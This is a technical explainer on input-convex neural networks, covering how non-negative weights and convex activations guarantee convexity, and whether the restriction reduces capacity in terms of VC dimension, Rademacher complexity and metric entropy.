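# Convexity as self-regularisation: restricting a neural network's hypothesis class to improve generalisation

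## What is a convex network, and what does self-regularisation mean?

A convex network is a neural network whose output is a convex function of its input, whatever weights it learns. It is usually called an input-convex neural network (ICNN), a design introduced by Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017) in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. They wanted convexity for optimisation, since every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum and one can therefore find the input with the smallest output by going downhill. They used this to fill in missing halves of face photographs and to choose actions in reinforcement learning. Their main experiments used networks that were convex in only some of the inputs, because their applications did not need convexity in all of them.

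In *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks that were convex in all of their inputs as ordinary image classifiers, and reported much less overfitting than in unrestricted networks. They described convexity as a form of self-regularisation, meaning that the architecture rules out some functions in advance and the training objective needs no added penalty.

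### Hypothesis classes and overfitting

A model's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can represent as its parameters vary. Training picks one of these functions. For the formula ax + b, the class is the set of straight lines. For a large neural network, the class is vast and usually includes functions that fit all the noise in the training data, including mislabelled examples. A model overfits when training picks a function that fits this noise and therefore does worse on new data.

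The generalisation gap, a common measure of overfitting, is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on test data not used in training. The gap can narrow even when test accuracy falls. Suppose one classifier scores 95% on the training data and 80% on the test data, while a restricted version scores 78% and 75%. The restriction narrows the gap from 15 points to 3 but lowers test accuracy by 5 points. Three claims about convex networks therefore need separate evidence: that their hypothesis class is smaller, that their generalisation gap is narrower, and that their test accuracy is higher.

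Regularisation is a loose name for almost anything that improves performance on new data. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) distinguishes two traditional kinds. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, so training minimises L(W) + α‖W‖, where L is the loss, ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Implicit regularisation comes from an adjustable feature of the training procedure, such as early stopping.

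### Convex functions

A function f is convex if, for any two inputs x and y and any number θ between 0 and 1,

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y).

The left side is the function's value at a point between x and y. The right side is the height, at that same point, of the straight line joining the graph's points at x and y. So between any two of its points, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. For example, x², |x| and eˣ are convex, while −x² and sin x are not. Every straight line is also convex, because it satisfies the condition with equality.

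Checking the inequality directly for a deep network would be impractical, so the construction relies on two standard rules for making new convex functions out of old ones, which Boyd and Vandenberghe set out in *Convex Optimization*.

The first rule is that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. Multiplying each function's convexity inequality by its weight and adding the results gives the same inequality for the sum. A negative weight would reverse the inequality it multiplies.

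The second rule concerns one function applied to the result of another. If g is convex, and h is both convex and non-decreasing, then h(g(x)) is convex. The proof takes two steps:

h(g(θx + (1 − θ)y)) ≤ h(θg(x) + (1 − θ)g(y)) ≤ θh(g(x)) + (1 − θ)h(g(y)).

The first step holds because g is convex, so the argument of h on the left is no larger than the one on the right, and h preserves that order because it never decreases. The second step follows from the convexity of h. If h can decrease, the composition may not be convex. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 and h(u) = u² are both convex, but their composition (x² − 1)² has two valleys, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them.

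### Building the network

Write x for the vector of inputs and zₖ for the vector of values in hidden layer k. A convex network computes

z₁ = g(U₀x + b₀), and then zₖ₊₁ = g(Wₖzₖ + Uₖx + bₖ) for each later layer.

Here U and W are matrices of weights, the vectors b are constants called biases, and g is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The network's output is the last z. Amos and colleagues proved that the output is convex in x if every entry of every Wₖ is non-negative and g is convex and non-decreasing. The entries of U and the biases can have either sign. The most common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max{0, u}, meets the condition on g. The older tanh and sigmoid functions are not convex, because each curves upward on one side of zero and downward on the other.

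*Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (Park and Kim, 2026) gives a short proof that goes layer by layer. The first layer computes U₀x + b₀. Each entry is a linear function plus a constant, so it is convex whatever the signs of the weights, and applying g keeps it convex by the second rule. If every entry of zₖ is convex, then each entry of Wₖzₖ is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, which is convex by the first rule. Adding Uₖx + bₖ keeps it convex, and so does applying g, by the second rule. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the output.

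These conditions are slightly stricter than necessary. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization*, point out that the activation in the first layer has to be convex but need not be non-decreasing. It acts on a linear function, for which the convexity inequality is an equality, so the activation doesn't have to preserve the inequality's direction. A first layer could use |u|, for example.

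A network with one input and three hidden units illustrates the rules. The first layer computes h₁ = max{0, x} and h₂ = max{0, 2 − x}, with a negative weight on x in h₂. The second layer computes max{0, h₁ + 3h₂ − 4}, with non-negative weights 1 and 3. The last column of the table gives the output when only the weight on h₁ changes, from 1 to −1.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + 3h₂ − 4 | Output | Output with weight −1 on h₁ |
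|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The slope of the original output, from left to right, is −3, then −2, then 0, then 1. A function of one variable is convex if its slope never decreases, so this output is convex. With the negative weight, convexity fails at x = 0. The outputs at −0.5 and 0.5 are 3.5 and 0, so the line between them passes through 1.75 at x = 0, which is below the function's value of 2.

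Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for convexity. If the weight on h₂ changes from 3 to −3 and the weight on h₁ stays at 1, the output becomes max{0, x − 4}, which is still convex. The construction therefore excludes some weight settings that would keep the output convex, but it removes the need to check the finished function.

### Skip connections and ELU

The terms Uₖx are skip connections, which carry the raw input directly to a deeper layer. Amos and colleagues call them passthrough layers. An ordinary network doesn't need them because it can pass a value through its layers unchanged. With ReLU, for example, it can compute max{0, x} − max{0, −x}, which equals x. A convex network can't do this because the subtraction requires a negative weight in the second layer, where such weights aren't allowed.

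Skip connections restore much of the lost expressiveness. For example, if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are linear functions of the input, z₁ = max{0, u₁ − u₂} and z₂ = max{0, z₁ + u₂ − u₃}, then z₂ + u₃ is the maximum of u₁, u₂ and u₃. The only weight between hidden units is 1, and the skip connections supply all the subtractions. Park and Kim use this pattern to show that a convex network with one unit per layer and m − 1 layers can exactly represent the maximum of any m linear functions.

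Sivaprasad and colleagues changed the activation function so that they could convert existing architectures without adding such connections. Their input output convex neural network, or IOC-NN, uses the exponential linear unit (ELU), introduced in *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015). ELU returns u when u is positive and α(eᵘ − 1) otherwise. Its slope is α just below zero and 1 above zero, so it is convex as long as α is at most 1. In practice, α is usually set to 1.

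ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. In a convex network without skip connections, each later layer therefore multiplies non-negative inputs by non-negative weights, so only its bias can make the sum negative. ELU keeps negative values negative. With α = 1, it maps −0.1 to about −0.095, but it still compresses large negative values, mapping −3 to about −0.95.

An ELU network with non-negative weights and no skip connections cannot represent f(x) = x over the whole number line, because ELU never falls below −α and the network's output therefore has a lower bound. On a bounded range, ReLU can represent it with the help of biases, since max{0, x + 10} − 10 equals x for every x above −10. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that ELU makes the identity mapping possible where ReLU does not. ELU's advantage probably lies more in how easily the network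 trains. In their tests, a convex ReLU network without skip connections did far worse than the ELU version. But Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, later trained convex ReLU networks without skip connections to nearly the accuracy of unrestricted ones by choosing better starting values. Standard methods draw the initial weights from a distribution centred on zero, which is impossible when the weights cannot be negative, so Hoedt and Klambauer used the biases to compensate.

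The other parts of a modern image classifier need few changes. A convolution is a weighted sum, so its filters need non-negative weights after the first layer. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, preserves convexity without modification. An IOC-NN has one convex output per class and predicts the class whose output is largest. The softmax function that turns these outputs into probabilities is not convex, but it preserves their order, so the prediction does not change.

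### Keeping the weights non-negative

Ordinary training can make entries of the W matrices negative, so Amos and colleagues set every negative entry to zero after each update. This clipping cancels part of the update, and Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) warn in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* that it can slow training. They suggest compensating with a moderately higher learning rate, with some care about stability.

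Sivaprasad and colleagues tried clipping, taking absolute values, shifting the weights, and exponentiation, and exponentiation gave the best results. After each update, their method replaces any negative weight w with e^(w − 5) and leaves the other weights unchanged. A weight of −0.01 becomes about 0.0067, and a weight of −1 becomes about 0.0025. Taking absolute values would have turned them into 0.01 and 1. The method is close to clipping, except that negative weights become small positive numbers instead of zero.

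Another option is to store an unrestricted number v and use v² or eᵛ as the weight, so that the weight can't be negative. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) lists both parameterisations as alternatives to clipping. Hoedt and Klambauer note that this changes the course of training, because training now differentiates through the square or exponential. They also mention work that only penalises negative weights. Because such a penalty is a soft constraint, it doesn't guarantee convexity.

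Batch normalisation can also break the guarantee of convexity. The IOC-NN classifiers use this technique, which rescales the values between layers by a learned factor, and a negative factor would make a convex function concave. Sivaprasad and colleagues constrained this factor too, but found that their networks kept the desirable properties without the constraint. A network without this constraint may well be convex, but its construction does not guarantee it.

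### Convex in the inputs, not in the weights

In machine learning, "convex" more often describes a training problem in which the loss is a convex function of the weights, so any minimum that training finds is the best one available. Training a convex network remains a non-convex problem, as Amos and colleagues state. They chose the term "input convex" to prevent confusion between the two meanings.

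A network can be convex in its input even though its training error is not convex in its weights. Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·max{0, wx}, with v non-negative. For any fixed weights, this is a convex function of x. Now train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive w, the squared error is (vw − 1)². The error is zero at v = 2, w = ½ and at v = ½, w = 2, but about 0.32 at their midpoint, v = w = 1.25. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the error is not convex in the weights. The cause is the product of an inner and an outer weight, which Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, give as the reason why training ordinary networks is non-convex. Restricting the signs of the weights does not remove this product.

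Zeger and Pilanci survey a separate line of research that rewrites the training of certain networks, mainly those with two layers, as a convex problem in other variables. Some of that work is also called "convex neural networks", but the networks it produces need not be convex functions of their inputs.

Training a convex network is therefore not guaranteed to find the best function in the class. Low training accuracy could mean that no convex function fits the data well, or that one does but training didn't find it.

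### Self-regularisation

Sivaprasad and colleagues define self-regularisation as the property that "the network itself has some functional constraints". This broad definition would also cover a network built so that raising an input can never lower its output. Under explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, a function with large weights stays in the hypothesis class, and training can still produce it if it fits the data well enough. A convex network, by contrast, cannot produce an output with a hump in it, however much data it is trained on. Martin and Mahoney use "implicit self-regularization" for a different idea, the structure that the training process itself leaves in the weights of unrestricted networks.

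To illustrate the definition, Sivaprasad and colleagues take a classifier based on a quadratic function of two variables:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₁x₂ + w₄x₁ + w₅x₂ + w₀.

This function is convex exactly when w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and w₃ lies between −2√(w₁w₂) and 2√(w₁w₂). The reason is that a convex function must not curve downward in any direction. Along a direction (s, t), the curvature of f has the sign of w₁s² + w₃st + w₂t². Setting t = 0 shows that w₁ cannot be negative, and setting s = 0 shows the same for w₂. When w₁ is positive, completing the square gives

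w₁(s + w₃t/2w₁)² + (w₂ − w₃²/4w₁)t²,

and this is non-negative in every direction only if w₃² is at most 4w₁w₂. When w₁ is zero, w₃ has to be zero as well.

With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the limit on w₃ is 2. If w₃ is 3 and the remaining coefficients are zero, f equals −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but 0 at their midpoint. The graph rises above the line joining those two points, so the convex version of the classifier excludes this function.

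The restriction leaves w₄, w₅ and w₀ free. The convex classifier has the same six coefficients as the unrestricted one, so counting parameters doesn't reveal that its hypothesis class is much smaller. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the function is convex about 19% of the time.

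## Why should a smaller hypothesis class overfit less?

Training picks a function that does well on the training data, and the more functions it can pick from, the more likely one of them does well by luck. Suppose a classifier guesses at random between two labels. Its chance of labelling all ten training examples correctly is 1 in 1,024. Among 1,024 such classifiers guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 63%. If one does, training would pick it, and it would have 100% accuracy on the training data but 50% on new data. Learning theory turns this observation into bounds on the generalisation gap.

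### The bound for a finite class

Take a class H of |H| functions, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n training examples that come independently from the same source as the new data. A function's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and its gap is the difference between the two. For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

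Pr(gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

This doesn't apply directly to a trained function, because training picked it by looking at the same examples. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, solves the problem by bounding the gaps of all the functions at once, so that the result holds whichever one training picks. (ERM is empirical risk minimisation, which means picking the function with the lowest training error.) The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

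Pr(some function in H has a gap > ε) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every function in the class has a gap of at most

√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.19 for a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions, 0.14 for a class of 2⁵⁰, and 0.04 for a single function.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a restriction has to remove nearly all of the functions to make much difference. In the quadratic example above, about 19% of the functions were convex. Keeping only 19% of a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions lowers the bound from 0.191 to 0.189. Halving the bound would require cutting the class to about 2²¹ functions.

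The bound is far too loose to be useful for a realistic network. Sutherland considers a network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, so its class has at most 2^800,000,000 members. A slightly different version of the bound requires about 28 billion training examples to guarantee, with only 50% probability, that the trained network's true error is within 20 percentage points of the best in the class. The bound is this loose partly because it adds up the probabilities as if the networks were unrelated, even though two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight have almost identical errors.

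### VC dimension

Most classes contain infinitely many functions, which makes ln|H| infinite. But two classifiers that give the same labels to all the training examples have the same training error, so one can count labellings instead of functions. With two possible labels, n points have 2ⁿ labellings. For example, a classifier might label as positive every point inside some interval of the number line. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but on 1,000 points they produce only 500,501 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings.

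A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) work out several cases in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain neither, either or both of two points, but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s. Linear classifiers with d inputs, which label everything on one side of a hyperplane as positive, have VC dimension d + 1.

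Write D for the VC dimension. A result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the number of labellings of n points is at most (en/D)^D once n is at least D. The count can double with every extra point up to D points, but beyond that it grows only polynomially. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, uses this to show that, averaged over training sets, the largest amount by which any function's true error exceeds its training error is at most

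√(2D(ln n + 1 − ln D) / n).

With 1,000 examples, this is about 0.17 for intervals and 0.44 for unions of up to ten intervals. Researchers are still improving the constants in such results, as in *A Refinement of Vapnik--Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026).

Blumer and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose some function in the class labels every example correctly, and we want a true error of at most 5% with 95% probability. Any learning method then needs at least about 0.8D examples for the least favourable source of data. The proof uses data that come only from D points the class can shatter. The learner can only guess the labels of points it didn't see in training, because they can't be inferred from the labels it did see. Learning from real data may take far fewer examples.

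Requiring convexity can reduce VC dimension greatly or not at all. Suppose a classifier labels an input positive wherever a convex function of one variable is below zero. If the function is negative at two points, it is negative everywhere between them, so the positive region is an interval and the class of such classifiers has VC dimension 2. Without the convexity requirement, the VC dimension would be infinite.

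With two inputs, however, the convex classifiers have infinite VC dimension too. Blumer and colleagues show that convex polygons with at most s sides can shatter 2s + 1 points evenly spaced on a circle. A convex polygon is the region where the maximum of several linear functions is at most zero, and such a maximum is a convex function. The number of sides has no limit, so convex functions can shatter arbitrarily many points.

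### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of points, which may look nothing like the actual data. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on the training inputs themselves. Give each input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that best agreement:

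Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

For infinite classes, a supremum replaces the maximum. For two inputs x₁ < x₂ and classifiers that output +1 or −1, the average is over four equally likely sign patterns. The table gives the best agreement for each pattern. A threshold classifier outputs +1 above some cut-off and −1 below it.

| Class | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
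| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always +1 or always −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Thresholds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All classifiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For such classifiers, the expected largest gap in the class is at most the expected Rademacher complexity. The random signs come from estimating the true error on a second sample of the same size. Swapping an example in one sample with its counterpart in the other leaves the distribution of the samples unchanged, but it flips the sign of that pair's contribution to the gap. A class that can't match random signs therefore can't have a large gap on average.

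Rademacher complexity also applies to functions with numerical outputs. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use a version for functions with several outputs, with a separate random sign for each output on each example. This suits an image classifier with one output per class. Lei and Xie also note that many existing bounds are vacuous for large networks, meaning the bounds guarantee nothing.

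### Subsets cannot have higher capacity

If every function in a class A also belongs to a class B, then A cannot have higher capacity than B. A has no more functions than B, and its VC dimension is no higher because B can produce any labelling that A can. Its Rademacher complexity is no higher either, because B can fit random labels at least as well as A can. A's metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within a given error, is also no higher, provided that the approximating functions can come from outside the class.

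If some of a network's weights are required to be non-negative and nothing else changes, the new hypothesis class is a subset of the original. The capacity argument for convex networks is correct up to this point, but a subset can have the same capacity as the full class. For example, the class of convex polygons in the plane and the class of all polygons in the plane both have infinite VC dimension.

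The argument also doesn't quite fit the experiments of Sivaprasad and colleagues. Their unrestricted networks used ReLU, while the IOC-NNs used ELU and had extra units in the first layer, so an IOC-NN can represent some functions that its unrestricted counterpart cannot. The functions an IOC-NN can represent are a subset of those an ELU network of the same size can represent, but that network is a different baseline from the ReLU one.

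### Approximation and estimation error

A model can have a small gap between training and test accuracy without being accurate. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten equally common classes, so a predictor that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time on both the training and the test images, and its gap is zero. When Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a convex convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 10.2% accuracy on the training data and 9.9% on the test data. The small gap shows that the network didn't memorise the labels, but not that it would classify images accurately if trained on correct ones.

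Write L(h) for the true error of h, and L° for the lowest true error that any function could have. Let h* be the best function in the class and ĥ the one that training picks. The excess error of ĥ has two parts:

L(ĥ) − L° = [L(h*) − L°] + [L(ĥ) − L(h*)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the price of leaving better functions out of the class. The second is the estimation error, the price of choosing within the class on the basis of finite data. Restricting the class can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged. It usually lowers the available bound on the estimation error. If every gap in the class is at most ε, and L̂ is the training error, then

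L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington give this result for finite classes. The estimation error is thus at most twice the bound on the gap. In the example above, that limit is 0.38 for 2¹⁰⁰ functions and 0.28 for 2⁵⁰. If the restriction raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error, test accuracy falls even if the gap narrows.

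For example, suppose the input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.8. The best single interval runs from 0 to 0.8 and is wrong 20% of the time, so the class of single intervals has an approximation error of 20%, which more data can't reduce. Unions of two intervals have no approximation error here, but their VC dimension is 4 instead of 2, so the bound on their estimation error is higher. The larger class does better once there is enough data, but the smaller one might do better with very few examples.

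The middle step of the inequality assumes that training finds the function with the lowest training error. Training a convex network doesn't guarantee this, so poor optimisation can add further error. The bound on the gap doesn't need this assumption.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians often describe the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Suppose we train a model many times on different training sets of the same size and record its prediction at one input each time. The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the correct value, and the variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus any noise in the outcome.

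A small class often has high bias. It also often has low variance, because it has less freedom to fit the chance features of each training set. But bias is different from approximation error. Suppose we estimate a quantity whose true value is 1 from ten measurements with noise of variance 4. Their mean has no bias and a variance of 0.4, so its expected squared error is 0.4. Half their mean has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1, which gives a lower error of 0.35. In both cases the class is the set of all constants, which includes the correct value, so the approximation error is zero. The bias of the second estimate comes from how the method chooses within the class.

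A smaller class does not always have lower variance. If the true value is 0 and there is plenty of data, the best-fitting constant between −1 and 1 will usually be close to 0. A class that contains only −1 and 1 is smaller, but its best-fitting constant will jump between the two from one training set to the next. The claim that convex networks have lower variance therefore needs its own evidence.

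### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation, another idea of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is a way to choose how large the class should be. It starts with a series of classes, each containing the one before, and finds the function with the lowest training error in each. It then adds a capacity term to each function's training error and picks the function with the lowest total. The table shows an invented case with three classes and 1,000 training examples. The capacity term is the finite-class bound, with δ = 0.05 split equally between the classes so that all three bounds hold together with 95% probability.

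| Functions in class | Training error | Capacity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The method picks the middle hypothesis class. The largest one fits the training data slightly better, but not by enough to make up for its greater capacity.

Blumer and colleagues show that this kind of preference can make learning possible even when the full class has infinite VC dimension, as the class of unions of any number of intervals does. An algorithm that returns the fewest intervals that fit the training data can still learn, and the number of examples it needs depends on how many intervals the correct answer has. They describe this as a case where Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, provably works.

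Self-regularisation involves no comparison between classes, because someone who builds a convex network commits to the restricted class whatever the training error turns out to be. Structural risk minimisation would compare it with the unrestricted network and keep the restriction only if the reduction in capacity outweighed the increase in training error. People usually make this comparison with validation data, examples set aside from training, because the capacity terms for neural networks are very loose.

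### Do the VC figures support convex networks?

Sivaprasad and colleagues make two comparisons of VC dimension to argue that convexity reduces capacity. The first is between a polyhedral classifier, which labels the intersection of m half-spaces as positive, and a mixture of m experts, which combines m simple classifiers with weights that depend on the input. The polyhedral classifier's VC dimension is at most 2(d + 1)m log(3m), while the mixture's is at most a constant times m⁴d². They call the difference "a huge reduction in the overall representation capacity".

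These are upper bounds for two different models, so a difference between them doesn't show that the true values differ. If one box weighs at most 10 kg and another at most 1,000 kg, the first could still be heavier.

The polyhedral formula, which follows from a lemma of Blumer and colleagues with the logarithm in base 2, can be a loose bound. For ten half-planes it gives about 294, but Blumer and colleagues also prove that the exact value is 21. The formula is a better guide in four or more dimensions, where *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) proves that the VC dimension grows in proportion to dm log m.

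The figure for mixtures is an upper bound from *The VC Dimension for Mixtures of Binary Classifiers* (Jiang, 2000), which also gives a lower bound of only m. For one simple type of expert with a single input, Jiang proves that the VC dimension is exactly m, while the upper bound grows like m⁴. These bounds would prove a reduction only if the lower bound for mixtures exceeded the upper bound for polyhedral classifiers, and it does not. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe polyhedral classifiers as a special class of mixtures. If so, their VC dimension can't be higher than that of mixtures, but the cited bounds don't show that it is lower.

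The VC dimension for polyhedra is also finite more because m is limited than because the polyhedra are convex, since convex polygons with unlimited sides have infinite VC dimension. The comparison applies only to a network with a single convex output, because an IOC-NN with one output per class compares several convex functions, and Sivaprasad and colleagues show that the resulting regions need not be convex.

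Their second comparison is exact. Legenstein and Maass (2008) prove in *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* that requiring each weight of a linear classifier to have a fixed sign lowers its VC dimension from d + 1 to d. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, this lowers the VC bound above only from 0.336 to 0.335. Legenstein and Maass conclude that the worst-case guarantees for sign-constrained classifiers are "only marginally better". Convexity doesn't require this constraint anyway, since a linear function is convex whatever the signs of its weights.

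Other results from Legenstein and Maass better support sign constraints. When they drew n random points in n dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, the fraction of sets that a classifier with non-negative weights could shatter fell exponentially as n grew. An unrestricted linear classifier can shatter any n linearly independent points. The constraint matters most when the points increase in every coordinate. A classifier with non-negative weights that labels one point positive must then label all later points positive, so at most n + 1 labellings are possible.

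The sign-constrained classifier can therefore label 100 linearly independent points in this order in at most 101 ways, while the unrestricted classifier can label them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Its Rademacher complexity on these points is at most about 0.30, compared with 1 for the unrestricted classifier, even though their VC dimensions are 100 and 101 respectively. Sign constraints can thus greatly reduce capacity on some data while hardly changing the VC dimension. It is unclear how far this carries over to a convex network, because its first layer can have weights of either sign and so can undo the ordering of the inputs before they reach the constrained layers.

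## How much smaller is the class of convex functions?

Metric entropy can measure how much convexity shrinks the class, because it counts functions only up to a chosen accuracy. With two or more inputs, VC dimension is infinite for both convex and unrestricted classifiers, so it doesn't capture the difference.

### Metric entropy

Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their values at any input. A set of functions covers a class to within ε if every member of the class is within ε of some function in the set. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set, and metric entropy is the logarithm of that number (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2012, *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions*).

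The five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.1. Four would not be enough, because each constant covers an interval of length 0.2. The metric entropy at ε = 0.1 is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6. At ε = 0.01, covering the class takes 50 constants, and the entropy is about 3.9.

For a class with p parameters, the covering number typically grows like (1/ε)^p, so the entropy grows like p ln(1/ε). Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3p to the entropy. The class of all convex functions has no fixed number of parameters, and its entropy grows much faster, as a power of 1/ε.

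### Lipschitz functions with and without convexity

The usual comparison is between functions that share a limit on their steepness. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y. Suppose the functions have d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that L and the limit on the functions' size are fixed. The entropy of this class then equals ε^(−d) up to a constant factor.

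The entropy is at least this large because the class contains many different arrangements of small bumps. With one input and L = 2, a tent-shaped bump 0.01 high needs a base 0.01 wide, so 100 bumps fit side by side. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ functions. Any two of these differ by 0.01 somewhere, so no function can be within 0.004 of both. A set that covers the class to within 0.004 therefore has at least 2¹⁰⁰ members. With d inputs, 100^d bumps fit. García and Petersen (2025) use a similar construction in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, and cite Kolmogorov and Tihomirov for the original entropy argument.

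The entropy is also at most of order ε^(−d). Suppose we divide the inputs into small cubes with sides of about ε and round the function's value in each cube to a multiple of ε. Values in neighbouring cubes can differ by only a few steps, so each cube adds only a few choices. The logarithm of the number of combinations is therefore proportional to the number of cubes, which is about ε^(−d).

If the functions must also be convex, the entropy falls to order ε^(−d/2). Guntuboyina and Sen report that Bronshtein proved this in 1976, with upper and lower bounds. Adding a tent to a convex function usually makes it non-convex, but replacing part of its curve with the straight line joining the ends of that part keeps it convex. For x² between 0 and 1, a line across a stretch of width w rises above the curve by at most w²/4, so a change of 0.01 needs a stretch 0.2 wide. Only five such stretches fit,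 which gives 2⁵ = 32 functions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ using tents. For a change of 0.0001, there is room for 10,000 tents but only 50 straightened stretches.

Guntuboyina and Sen use a version of this construction with d inputs. They flatten patches of a bowl-shaped function. Flattening a patch of width √η changes the function's height by an amount proportional to η, and about η^(−d/2) such patches fit in the domain.

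Bronshtein's upper bound comes from the geometry of convex sets. The points on or above the graph of a convex function with d inputs form a convex set in d + 1 dimensions. *Entropy of convex functions on Rᵈ* (2015) reports Bronshtein's result that the entropy of convex sets within a bounded region of D dimensions is of order ε^(−(D−1)/2), which becomes ε^(−d/2) when D = d + 1. *Bracketing numbers of convex and m-monotone functions on polytopes* (2015) describes how this result carries over from sets to functions. The limit on steepness matters here because it ensures that two functions are close whenever the sets above their graphs are.

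Requiring convexity thus reduces the entropy to its square root, ignoring constants. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the entropy falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁵. In the earlier example of quadratic functions, keeping only the convex 19% lowered the logarithm of the class's size by just 1.7.

### Why convexity acts like a limit on the second derivative

Functions with bounded second derivatives also have entropy of order ε^(−d/2). Because their slope can change only at a limited rate, a bump of width w can't be higher than some multiple of w². A bump of height ε therefore needs a width of at least order √ε.

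Convexity has the same effect, even though a convex function can have sharp corners, as |x| does at zero. This is because the slope of a convex function of one variable can only rise. For the function to dip ε below the straight line across a stretch of width w, its slope must rise by at least 4ε/w. With m equal stretches between 0 and 1, the slope must rise by at least 4εm² in total. If it can rise only from 0 to 2, and ε is 0.01, then m is at most 7. The parabola above achieved 5. This limit doesn't apply to Lipschitz functions in general, because their slopes can rise and fall repeatedly. A limit on the second derivative restricts how fast the slope changes at each point, while convexity and the limit on steepness together restrict how much it changes overall. Both allow about 1/√ε separate changes of size ε.

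This result requires the limit on steepness. Guntuboyina and Sen give the example of the functions max{0, 1 − 2ʲt} for t between 0 and 1, with j = 1, 2, 3, …. They are all convex with values between 0 and 1, but they fall more and more steeply near t = 0, and any two differ by at least ½ somewhere. No finite set can cover them to within 0.2, so the entropy is infinite. Guntuboyina and Sen prove that, even with no limit on steepness, the entropy is again of order ε^(−d/2) if distance means an average difference instead of the largest one.

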